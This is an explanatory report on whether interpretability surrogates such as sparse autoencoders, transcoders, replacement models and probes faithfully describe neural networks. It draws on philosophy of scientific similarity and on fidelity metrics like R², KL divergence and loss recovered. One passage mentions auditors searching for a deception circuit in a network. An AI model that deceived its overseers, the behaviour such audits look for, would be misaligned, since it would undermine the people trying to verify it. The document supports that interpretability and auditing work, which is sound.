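# Can resemblance show that an interpretability surrogate describes a neural network faithfully?

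## What is an interpretability surrogate, and what does it claim about a network?

An interpretability surrogate is a simpler model that researchers fit to the internal states or outputs of a trained neural network, called the target network, and then study in its place. Researchers use surrogates because nobody wrote the procedure that a large network follows. Developers design the training process, which adjusts the network's weights, but they don't specify how the resulting network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical bar for success, which is to know enough about the mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other goal such as controlling it.

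Other fields also use surrogates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the general method as choosing a class of models that people can read, such as decision trees, rule lists or sparse linear models, and fitting one of them to the outputs of a complex "teacher" model. Most of these surrogates only have to match the teacher on a finite set of examples. A stricter kind is meant to reproduce the teacher exactly, over all possible inputs or some part of them. The survey connects this goal to computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 warning that an approximate surrogate adds opacity and possible error of its own.

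Those surrogates copy a model's answers, but interpretability researchers now mostly use surrogates that copy something inside the model.

### Layers, activations and superposition

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the text first becomes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each position in the sequence gets its own vector. Every layer then adds two things to that vector. An attention module brings in information from other positions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The units in the middle are the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,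 a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts it into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector $h$ of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input position. Anyone who holds the weights can print it out, but it is hard to interpret because a single number often doesn't stand for a single concept. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. There is even less reason to expect each coordinate to have its own meaning in the residual stream, since no operation there singles out one axis over another. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of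 activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation in some settings and list a fair number of nonlinear counterexamples.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis says that networks encode many more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between features. This would explain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron's axis would partly align with many of these directions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls superposition the likely cause. But Barez and colleagues write that it remains a hypothesis for large language models,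 since polysemantic neurons can arise even when the features do not outnumber the neurons, and the methods built to undo superposition can return interpretable directions even when there is no superposition. So a dictionary of interpretable features is not, on its own, evidence that the network stores features in superposition, as the method assumes.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the surrogate built on that assumption. Researchers collect activations from one place in the target network and train a small second network to rebuild each of them from a few entries of a large dictionary. The encoder turns an activation $h$ of $d$ numbers into a code $z$ of $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and the decoder turns the code back into an activation:

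$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space, and the matching number in $z$ is its strength on this input. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total strength of the active entries. Without the penalty, as Shu and colleagues explain, the SAE could reconstruct activations without separating anything in them. (Designers usually also hold every dictionary entry to length one. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the entries to match.) Later variants swap the penalty for a hard rule, such as keeping only the $k$ largest strengths.

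A made-up case shows what the two terms do. Let activations have two dimensions, $(x,y)$, and give the dictionary three entries, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$. Let the encoder compute

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(y-2x),\quad z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-2),$$

and set the decoder's bias to zero. For the activation $(3,4)$ the three sums come to $-1$, $-2$ and $5$, so the code is $(0,0,5)$ and the decoder returns $5\,d_3=(3,4)$. The reconstruction is perfect. With $\lambda=0.1$ the loss is $0+0.1\times5=0.5$.

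But the code $(3,4,0)$ also rebuilds the activation perfectly, as $3d_1+4d_2$, at a loss of $0.7$. Both codes have zero squared error, so the first has a lower loss only because its penalty is smaller. Yet they describe the activation in completely different ways. In the first code, a single thing is present at strength 5, while in the second, two different things are present at strengths 3 and 4. Neither term of the loss measures which of these the network's earlier layers actually wrote into the activation.

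The same toy example shows two smaller defects. First, the penalty pulls strengths below their correct values, which the literature calls shrinkage. Lowering the strength of $d_3$ from 5 to 4.95 introduces a slight error but still reduces the loss, to 0.4975. Second, the encoder can miss the best code. For the activation $(3,3)$, it gives $(0,0,4)$, which reconstructs the activation as $(2.4,3.2)$ at a loss of 0.8, although the code $(3,3,0)$ would have been exact, with a loss of 0.6. Older dictionary methods ran a separate search for a good code for each activation. An SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass without that search, which makes the method practical on language models.

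Researchers use "feature" both for whatever the network encodes and for an entry in the SAE's dictionary. The dispute is over whether the two are the same, so it is safer to use "feature" only for the dictionary entry, which has a direction and a strength on each input.

### Transcoders, replacement models and probes

An SAE takes an activation as given. It offers no account of the MLP that produced it. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this gap. An SAE feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so anyone tracing features back through an MLP ends up with an unmanageably large diagram. A transcoder goes around the neurons. It has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

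$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h^{\mathrm{in}}+b_{\mathrm{in}}),\qquad h^{\mathrm{out}}\approx W_{\mathrm{out}}z+b_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

SAEs and transcoders can differ only in their training objective. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, trained both with identical architectures on the same MLPs. The SAEs had to reconstruct the MLP's output from that output, while the transcoders had to predict it from the MLP's input. The scale of this work has grown since 2024, when Dunefsky worked with language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Training such surrogates can take billions of tokens, and the language model stays fixed throughout.

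A replacement model is the target network with some of its parts swapped for surrogates, such as a transcoder that predicts an MLP's output and takes its place. The best-known version, which Ameisen and colleagues described in 2025, uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Attention is unchanged. The transcoders learn to match MLP outputs, but the assembled model must also match the network's final predictions, and errors that look small at each layer can add up. Barez and colleagues report that with every MLP replaced, the model picked the original's top next token on only about half of the prompts. To analyse a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local version of the replacement model. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original network's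 run on that prompt, and add correction terms for the transcoders' errors.

The linear probe is the simplest surrogate of the lot. Researchers gather activations, label each with some property of the input (the sentiment of a sentence, say, or a word's part of speech), and fit

$$\hat y = g(W_{\mathrm{probe}}h+b_{\mathrm{probe}}),$$

where $g$ leaves the result alone for regression and turns it into class probabilities for classification. What the probe learns to match is the label, and the label comes from the researcher. SAEs and transcoders at least train on numbers that the target network computed. A probe's target may be something that the network never computes in any form.

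### Three claims

People can use a surrogate to make three different claims about a network. The output claim is that the surrogate predicts what the network will do. The representation claim is that it shows what the network's activations stand for. The computation claim is that it shows how the network gets from input to output.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A surrogate that added and carried, as a person might, would predict that transformer's correct answers perfectly but give a false account of how it computes them. The representation claim can also hold without the computation claim, because an activation may contain leftover information from earlier processing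 that no later layer reads. A computation claim can be partly right even when the output claim fails. For example, a circuit (a set of network components, with the connections between them, that is supposed to produce some behaviour) may capture the main mechanism but leave out backup pathways and edge cases.

Researchers usually read an SAE as making the representation claim, that an activation consists of particular features at particular strengths. They read a probe as making a much narrower representation claim, that the activation carries information about one named property. Sharkey and colleagues class probes as concept-based work, in which researchers choose a concept and then look for components that match it. They class SAEs as reverse engineering, in which researchers divide the network into components and then ask what each is for. An SAE can therefore be wrong about which features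 to include. A transcoder usually makes the computation claim, since people use it to say which features cause which others to become active. A complete replacement model makes the output claim as well.

Training does not check that a surrogate's features are things the network represents, or that its steps are the network's steps. An SAE's loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, a transcoder's rewards accurate and sparse prediction of one layer's output, and a probe's rewards correct labels. Barez and colleagues list as a standard pitfall the inference that an SAE rebuilds a network's computation because it rebuilds the activations, since the SAE may reach the right vector by a different algorithm. Transcoders are more exposed to this problem than their reputation suggests. A transcoder imitates an MLP's computation in the sense that it maps the same inputs to nearly the same outputs,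 which is the output claim at the scale of a single layer. The MLP may use quite different steps, and matching outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output on every test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is mainly about surrogates that put a network's states into words, makes this point about replacement models generally. An explanation drawn from one is first an explanation of the substitute, much as a finding in a laboratory animal is first a finding about that animal.

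### "Faithful" and "certify"

Researchers usually call a surrogate "faithful" if it represents its target well, but they use the word for quite different measurements. *DifFRACT* uses it for the normalised squared error of the reconstruction, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses it for relative error and explained variance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares Jacobians, which describe how much each output would change if each input changed slightly, so a faithful transcoder in that paper responds to small input changes as the original layer does. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is often called faithful if removing it degrades a behaviour and the circuit alone can reproduce that behaviour.

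Reconstruction fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the network's activations, and behavioural fidelity measures how well it matches the network's outputs. These scores may be evidence of faithfulness, but this report calls a description faithful only if what it says about the target network is true. Faithfulness in this sense is a property of claims, so the same SAE can support both a faithful description and an unfaithful one. For example, "Fifty entries of this dictionary approximate this activation closely" may be true while "the network represents these fifty things" is false. Faithfulness is called mechanistic when the claim is about the steps of the computation.

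A standard certifies a description if passing the standard justifies believing the description within a stated scope. This doesn't require proof, but the scope must specify which claim is certified, about which part of the network, and on which inputs. For example, Barez and colleagues advise auditors to report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top tenth of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. Some authors use "certify" in a narrower, statistical sense, for establishing a bound that holds with a stated probability. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) proposes a certification framework for SAEs and defines a proxy that feeds the SAE's reconstruction into the rest of the network and reads off the predictions. A bound on how far those predictions differ from the original network's would support the output claim, but the representation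 claim would need a further argument.

It also matters whether a surrogate could have failed the standard. The local replacement model matches the original network exactly on its chosen prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this happens because the correction terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Bad transcoders would therefore produce the same exact match, but with larger corrections.

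## When is a model similar enough to its target to be valid?

Under a similarity standard, a model is valid if it resembles its target in stated respects and to a stated degree. Interpretability researchers rely on such a standard whenever they accept a sparse autoencoder because it reconstructs a network's activations to within a small error. Philosophers of science have argued about these standards for decades, mainly for physical and biological models. Ronald Giere is the most prominent defender of the similarity view.

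*Similarity and Scientific Representation* (Toon, 2012) quotes Giere's account, on which scientists who use a model put forward a "theoretical hypothesis", a claim that some real system is similar to the model in certain respects and to a certain degree. For the earth and the moon, the hypothesis might be that their positions and velocities are very close to those of two particles that attract each other with an inverse-square force. This hypothesis could be false. It is also limited to positions and velocities. Point particles have no oceans, so using the model to study tides would go beyond the hypothesis.

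Giere has to name respects and degrees because, as Nelson Goodman objected in 1972, any two things resemble each other in some respect. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, retells one of Goodman's examples, which uses a green square, a red square and a red circle. The red square matches the green square in shape and the circle in colour, and nothing about the figures makes either pairing the right one. Likewise, an SAE is always "similar" to its target network, if only because both multiply vectors by matrices. So a claim of similarity has no content until someone specifies the respect. After that, the word "similar" adds very little, since "the rebuilt activation is within 5% of the original" is a complete claim without it. What a similarity standard can establish therefore depends on which respects people choose.

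### Being about a network and being right about it

Philosophers have used similarity to explain both what makes a model represent its target and what makes that representation accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) separates these two questions, which helps because many of the famous objections to similarity concern only the first.

Suárez (2003), in *Scientific Representation*, argued that representation cannot consist in similarity. Similarity usually runs both ways, but a photograph of a cracked aeroplane wing represents the wing without the wing representing the photograph. Similarity also isn't sufficient for representation. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand leaves a trail that happens to look like Winston Churchill, but the ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. Nor is similarity necessary,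 because a model can get its target badly wrong and still be a model of it. If representation required resemblance, J. J. Thomson's inaccurate model of the atom would not have been a model of the atom at all.

Suárez accepts that similarity is a common means of representation, in that scientists often use it to reason from a model to its target. Poznic (2016) replied in *Representation and similarity* that Suárez's arguments do not refute the intuition that representation involves similarity.

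Giere's answer was that a model represents part of the world only when a scientist uses it to do so, for some purpose, by claiming specific similarities between the two. This gives representation a direction, and it allows for wrong models, since the claimed similarities may not exist. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the scientist's intentions are then what make the model a representation, and similarity is left as a test of its accuracy. This is no great loss for interpretability. When researchers train an SAE on a network's activations to study that network, it is clear which network the SAE represents, and the disagreement is about whether it does so accurately.

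Toon thinks Giere's account still has a gap, because you can claim specific similarities between two things for a purpose without using one to represent the other. Suppose you inspect car A in a showroom, and the salesperson tells you that car B came off the same production line. You conclude that car B has a similar engine size and top speed. You have compared the two cars, but you haven't used car A to represent car B.

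An object can resemble its target and stand for it without being a model of the feature they share. Toon imagines someone who picks toy blocks at random to stand for molecules, and the block for methane happens to be a tetrahedron, the shape formed by the bonds in a methane molecule. People can note this similarity and still use the block only as a token. The block becomes a model of methane's shape only when they treat its shape, but not its colour, as a claim about the molecule.

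SAEs have this problem too. The two codes that rebuild the activation $(3,4)$ perfectly contradict each other if researchers read each active entry as something the network represents, but not if they read only the rebuilt vector as a claim about the network. The reconstruction error is zero on either reading, so researchers have to say which one they intend.

Toon also points out that talk of "fit" between models and the world doesn't avoid old puzzles about whether scientific words refer to anything, though Giere hoped it would, because a theoretical hypothesis is a sentence. Watson and Crick's hypothesis about their DNA model depends on whether "base pairs" refers to something in the molecule. A hypothesis about an SAE likewise depends on whether "the features that the network uses" refers to anything in the network.

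### Counting what matches and what doesn't

The phrase "in certain respects and to a certain degree" is still vague. The philosopher Michael Weisberg tried to make it exact with a formula he adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, was studying how people judge likeness. His subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. No measure of distance can reproduce that judgment, because the distance from one point to another is the same in both directions. So Tversky described each object by a set of features instead. If $A$ is the set of features of object $a$, and $B$ is the set for $b$, then

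$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

Here $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The three coefficients weight the features that both objects have, those that only $a$ has and those that only $b$ has. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the score can depend on which object comes first.

Weisberg turned this difference into a ratio, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. He also divided features into attributes (a system's states and patterns) and mechanisms (the rules that produce them). His main example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling put dimes and nickels on a chessboard to represent agents from two groups. Each agent wants at least 30% of its neighbours to belong to its own group, and moves to the nearest empty square if fewer do. The board ends up heavily segregated even though no agent wants that.

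The clusters on the board are attributes of Schelling's model, while the preference and the rule for moving are its mechanisms. Philadelphia also has clusters, but its residents almost certainly don't all share one simple preference.

Weisberg (2015), in *Biology and Philosophy symposium on Simulation and Similarity*, gives the formula in full for a model $m$ and a target $t$:

$$S(m,t)=\frac{\theta f(M_a\cap T_a)+\rho f(M_m\cap T_m)}{\begin{aligned}&\theta f(M_a\cap T_a)+\rho f(M_m\cap T_m)+\alpha f(M_a-T_a)\\&+\beta f(M_m-T_m)+\gamma f(T_a-M_a)+\delta f(T_m-M_m)\end{aligned}}$$

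$M_a$ and $M_m$ are the model's attributes and mechanisms, and $T_a$ and $T_m$ are the target's. The numerator measures the features that the model and target share. The denominator adds to this the features that only the model has and those that only the target has. In the simplest version, every feature has the same weight, so $f$ counts the features in a set.

Here is a made-up case. A target network has 10 attributes and 5 mechanisms. A surrogate shares 8 of the attributes and 1 of the mechanisms, and it has 4 mechanisms of its own that the network lacks. It therefore misses 2 attributes and 4 mechanisms. The score depends on what counts:

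| What counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, equally | $9/(9+4+2+4)$ | $9/19\approx0.47$ |
| Attributes only | $8/(8+2)$ | $0.80$ |
| Mechanisms only | $1/(1+4+4)$ | $1/9\approx0.11$ |
| Shared and added attributes only | $8/(8+0)$ | $1.00$ |

The perfect score at the bottom comes from the version that Weisberg proposes for "how-possibly" modelling, where scientists only want to show that some plausible mechanism could produce a pattern. That version ignores mechanisms and the attributes that the surrogate missed. Schelling used his chessboard for this purpose. It shows one way a city could become segregated, but other mechanisms could produce the same clusters.

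The surrogate is the same in every row, but a lab that accepted any score above 0.75 would accept it under two of these weightings and reject it under the other two. The weightings also correspond to different claims. Ignoring the surrogate's mechanisms is reasonable if the claim is only that it predicts the network's outputs, but not if the claim is that it shows how the network computes them. Equal weighting is a poor compromise between these claims, because the resulting score of 0.47 hides both a good result and a terrible one. Reporting 0.80 and 0.11 separately would be more informative.

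The score also depends on how finely people divide up the features. Suppose they split each of the 8 shared attributes into 5 finer ones. This gives 41 shared features and leaves 10 unshared ones, so with equal weights the score rises from 0.47 to $41/51$, or about 0.80, even though the surrogate and the network haven't changed. An evaluation that compared thousands of activations but only a handful of mechanisms would be skewed in the same way.

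### Who sets the weights?

According to Weisberg, the scientific community decides how much weight to give each feature, based on its goals. Ideally, scientists can use background theory to determine which features matter most. Where there is little theory, he expects reasonable disagreement. He doesn't regard this flexibility as a defect, because it reflects how scientists who know the same facts can still judge a model differently. Making the weights explicit may help them work out why.

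That is a good use for the formula, but it doesn't certify a model. Interpretability has little theory of the kind Weisberg has in mind. Researchers haven't agreed on a list of the mechanisms in a language model, let alone on which ones matter most.

Wendy Parker, another philosopher of science, objected that Weisberg conflates several questions. According to Khosrowi's *Getting Serious about Shared Features* (2018), she found it unclear whether the formula is meant to explain why successful models succeed, how models generally relate to their targets, or why scientists judge things to be similar. Weisberg replied that it addresses all three.

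For anyone who wants to certify a surrogate, the important question is why successful models succeed, and on that question the reply seems weak. Tversky intended his axioms to describe how people judge similarity and made no claim about how they ought to. A formula could reproduce the judgments of experts perfectly while the experts were wrong about which similarities matter. Weisberg does say that the choice of weights is partly an empirical matter, to settle by asking whether a weighting serves the scientists' ends. But then someone has to find out whether models that score well do serve those ends. If low reconstruction error turned out to go with good predictions on new inputs, that finding would be the reason to trust an SAE with a low error. (Parker has since argued for judging models by their adequacy for a purpose.)

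One of Parker's other, more technical objections bears directly on surrogates. Suppose a model predicts a quantity $C$ correctly only because it underestimates $A$ and overestimates $B$ by amounts that cancel out. Weisberg answers that if the goal is to predict $C$, then $C$ should get the high weight, and errors in $A$ and $B$ hardly matter. That seems right for a weather forecast, but interpretability researchers may want to know about $A$ and $B$ themselves. A transcoder could overstate one feature and understate another yet still get the layer's output right, and anyone who read the strengths of those features as facts about the network would be wrong about both.

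Parker also asked what it means to "share" a feature that comes in degrees. In her example, a physical scale model of San Francisco Bay has a Froude number (a ratio engineers use to compare water flows) close but not equal to the real bay's. She finds it more natural to call the two numbers similar than to say that the model and the bay share a feature. Weisberg replied that a feature can be a range, so two systems share it if both values fall within some tolerance. Khosrowi points out that requiring strict identity instead would give low scores to many successful models, because almost all models approximate. He proposes that features can match in several ways, including identity, closeness and sameness of structure, depending on the model and its purpose.

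This is probably the most realistic account of how scientists work, but it leaves even more choices to the modeller. For an SAE, the modeller must decide whether a reconstructed activation that is off by 10% counts as a shared attribute or a missed one. In the example above, a stricter tolerance could turn several of the 8 matches into misses.

*It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) makes a more radical objection, which is that similarities in different respects don't combine into an overall similarity at all. The paper uses a version of an old puzzle about voting, which works equally well with surrogates. Suppose that researchers rank surrogates P, Q and R on how closely each resembles the network:

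| Respect | Closest | Middle | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | P | Q | R |
| Outputs | Q | R | P |
| Steps of the computation | R | P | Q |

Surrogate P is more similar to the network than Q in two respects out of three, Q is more similar than R in two out of three, and R is more similar than P in two out of three. If "more similar overall" means more similar in most respects, each surrogate is more similar to the network than one of its rivals and less similar than the other, so none is best. The paper then adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to show that the problem is general. If comparisons of overall similarity depend only on the comparisons in several separate respects, one respect must be a "dictator" that determines the overall comparison regardless of the others.

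On Weisberg's account, similarity depends on the modeller's intentions as well as on the model and the target, so those intentions can determine how much weight each feature gets. But two labs with different aims may rank the same surrogates differently without either being mistaken. A lab that picks its weights after seeing the results can also favour whichever surrogate it likes. At the least, a similarity standard needs weights that the lab fixed in advance and can defend.

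### Matching structure instead of features

Some philosophers prefer to ask whether a model and its target have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a structure as a set of objects and the relations among them, regardless of what the objects are. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one-to-one so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the matching relation holds among their partners in the other.

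Hardly any scientific model meets that condition. Newton da Costa and Steven French therefore work with partial relations, which may hold, fail to hold, or be undefined for a given set of objects. A partial isomorphism matches the cases where a relation definitely holds or definitely doesn't. Suppose researchers know that component $a$ of a network feeds component $b$ and that $b$ does not feed $c$, but have not tested for a connection between $a$ and $c$. A diagram with an arrow from $a$ to $b$, no arrow from $b$ to $c$, and a question mark between $a$ and $c$ is partially isomorphic to what they know.

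Using question marks for what is unknown makes this a more honest standard than full isomorphism, but also one that is easier to meet when people know less. At the extreme, a diagram of nothing but question marks matches a network that nobody has studied. A surrogate may also leave things out or distort them, and partial structures handle omissions better than distortions.

Systems that are physically quite different can have the same mathematical structure, as a pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit do. This is a reason to be careful about surrogates that reproduce a pattern of dependence among inputs and outputs. Another difficulty is that an isomorphism relates one structure to another, but a physical system has a structure only under some description, and different descriptions can give it different structures. One researcher may describe a network as neurons joined by weights,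 and another as directions in activation space that influence later directions. A surrogate could match one description perfectly without matching the other.

### Can a dissimilar model still be right?

On the similarity view, a model must be similar to its target to represent it. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, finds that the machine learning models scientists use to study the world outside the computer often seem not to meet this requirement. One of her cases is a neural network that classifies skin lesions. It takes in small, resized images as arrays of colour values and finds patterns by arithmetic in vector space, which resembles nothing that happens in a mole. On the similarity view, the network apparently fails to represent melanoma, and it is then hard to see how it could help anyone understand the disease.

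Sullivan rejects that conclusion and offers two ways to do so. One is to replace the similarity view with one on which a model represents its target if people can use it, with the right key, to draw true conclusions. She takes an example from the philosopher James Nguyen, a photograph of Barack Obama with the colours inverted. It looks less like him than an ordinary photograph does, but a viewer who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from both.

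The other way is to keep the similarity view and treat machine learning models like Schelling's chessboard, a highly simplified "toy model" that can still help people understand how something might happen. According to Sullivan, most machine learning models offer only this how-possibly understanding until scientists find independent evidence linking the model to the phenomenon.

Her argument has consequences for surrogates of neural networks, though it was not about them. If she is right, a surrogate need not fail just because it looks different from its target. It would also follow that a surrogate that looks very similar may only show how the network could work, which I think is uncomfortable for interpretability researchers.

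Sullivan also treats interpretability methods as simplified models in their own right, which can fail in the same ways.

Her first solution depends on having the right key, and she grants that people may not know it. Someone knows how the photograph came to be inverted, but nobody has a comparable record of how the entries of an SAE's dictionary relate to what the network does. With a contrived enough key, almost any object could yield true conclusions about almost any other, which brings back Goodman's problem. To check a key, researchers need to know something about the target that doesn't come from the surrogate.

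### Model organisms and the extrapolator's circle

Biologists have long had the same difficulty with model organisms, which are species they study to learn about another species, often humans. Suppose toxicologists want to know whether a chemical causes cancer in people. They can't ethically give it to people, so they give it to rats. The result carries over if rats and people process the chemical the same way. But to establish that, the toxicologists would have to know how people process it, and if they knew that, they would have much less need of the rats. Philosophers use the term "extrapolator's circle" for this problem of having to know the target already in order to validate a stand-in for it.

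Biologists can sometimes escape the circle. Toxicologists can compare the species at the few stages where they are most likely to differ, such as the action of a particular liver enzyme, without knowing the whole human mechanism. Rats and people also inherited much of their biochemistry from common ancestors, which gives biologists some reason to expect similarities that they haven't measured.

Unlike a rat, an SAE shares no such history with its target. It matches the network's activations because it was trained to, which gives little reason to expect it to match the network in other ways. A replacement model is a partial exception because its attention layers come from the original network.

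Interpretability researchers have much better access to their target than medical researchers have to a human patient. If they hold a network's weights, they can run the network on any input they like, read every activation, change any number and run it again. This access removes most of the circularity in judging whether a surrogate shares the network's attributes, because researchers can compare the surrogate's outputs and reconstructions with the network's own without a theory of the network. They must still generalize from the inputs they tested to those they didn't. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible inputs of just ten tokens, so they can only ever test a sample.

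A network's mechanisms are harder to specify than its outputs. In one sense the weights give researchers the whole mechanism, as a long list of multiplications and additions, but a surrogate that shared the whole list would be no easier to understand than the network. Researchers want a coarser description, such as that a small transformer does modular addition using Fourier transforms, and the weights don't directly give them one. To fill in $T_m$ in Weisberg's formula at this level, researchers must already know how the network works, which is what they built the surrogate to find out. So even with full access to the network, the circularity remains for the claim about computation, though it mostly disappears for the claim about outputs.

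The claim about representation falls somewhere between them. Full access lets researchers check that an SAE has reconstructed an activation, but it doesn't let them determine which way of dividing that activation into features the network itself uses, if any.

Researchers can still test a mechanism piece by piece, much as toxicologists compare a single enzyme. If a surrogate implies that changing one internal state will change another, they can change the first state in the network and check whether the second changes, without understanding the rest of the network. They can also try a method on a small network whose mechanism they already know, where they can fill in every term of the formula. But to trust the method on a large language model, they would have to extrapolate again, by assuming that it works there as it did on the small network.

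## How is resemblance to a network measured, and how high are the scores?

Researchers usually score a surrogate on its reconstruction fidelity, its behavioural fidelity or both. In Weisberg's terms, these scores count shared attributes but not shared mechanisms, so even a perfect score doesn't test whether the surrogate follows the same steps as the network.

### Matching the activations

The usual score for reconstruction fidelity is the fraction of variance explained, or $R^2$. For activations $h_i$ with average $\bar h$, and reconstructions $\hat h_i$,

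$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\|h_i-\hat h_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|h_i-\bar h\|^2}.$$

The denominator is the squared error of a baseline surrogate that always returns the average activation. The baseline scores 0, a perfect surrogate scores 1, and any surrogate worse than the baseline scores below 0. The score measures similarity as closeness in activation space, with more weight on directions along which the activations vary more.

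This weighting can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10, the second is 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. A surrogate that always gets the first coordinate right and always returns 0 for the second explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%. But if the later layers choose the next word using only the second coordinate, the surrogate's output contains none of the information they use.

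$R^2$ also means little without $L_0$, the average number of active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a baseline based on principal component analysis, which describes data along a new set of perpendicular axes. The baseline treats each axis as a feature. It rebuilds every activation perfectly because it only rotates the coordinates, but almost all of its features are active at once. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could also get a perfect score, with only one active feature per input, by keeping a separate entry for every activation. Nobody would learn anything about the network from either. Researchers therefore plot fidelity against $L_0$ and look for SAEs that do well on both.

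### Matching the outputs

To measure behavioural fidelity, researchers run the network up to some layer, replace that layer's activation with the surrogate's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They compare the resulting next-token probabilities $q$ with the original probabilities $p$.

The simplest comparison uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ for the tokens that actually came next. The rise in loss is

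$$\Delta L=L_{\text{spliced}}-L_{\text{orig}}.$$

This looks only at the probability of the correct token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole list of probabilities,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only if the two lists are identical. Top-token agreement is the cruder measure, the share of positions at which $p$ and $q$ have the same most likely token.

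These measures can disagree. Suppose the network gives "cat", "dog" and "fish" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the splice changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next word is "cat", the loss and the top token stay the same, but the KL divergence is 0.19. If the splice instead changes probabilities of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20 to 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, the KL divergence is only 0.001, but the top token changes from "cat" to "dog".

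KL divergence is the strictest of the three, perhaps stricter than necessary, since some of a network's preferences among unlikely words may be noise that nobody wants to explain. But it is the right measure for testing the claim that a surrogate preserves the network's predictions. A surrogate could change those predictions a lot without raising the average loss, if better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others.

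Papers often convert the loss into a percentage called loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{spliced}}-L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{orig}}-L_{\text{zero}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes a higher score of this kind as a more faithful reconstruction, which is fair if "faithful" refers only to the outputs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports a normalised loss score alongside KL divergence, and warns that such measures are insufficient for evaluating SAEs.

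Take a made-up network with an original loss of 2.5, a loss of 12 with the layer zeroed, and a loss of 2.9 with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in. Loss recovered is

$$\frac{2.9-12}{2.5-12}=\frac{9.1}{9.5}\approx96\%.$$

An SAE can score this high without capturing nearly everything, because the scale starts from a network that barely works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000\approx10.8$, so the zeroed network does worse than guessing. Almost any reconstruction that keeps the network working will therefore score high. If the lab instead replaced the activation with its average value rather than zero, and that gave a loss of 4.5, the same SAE would score only $(4.5-2.9)/(4.5-2.5)=80\%$.

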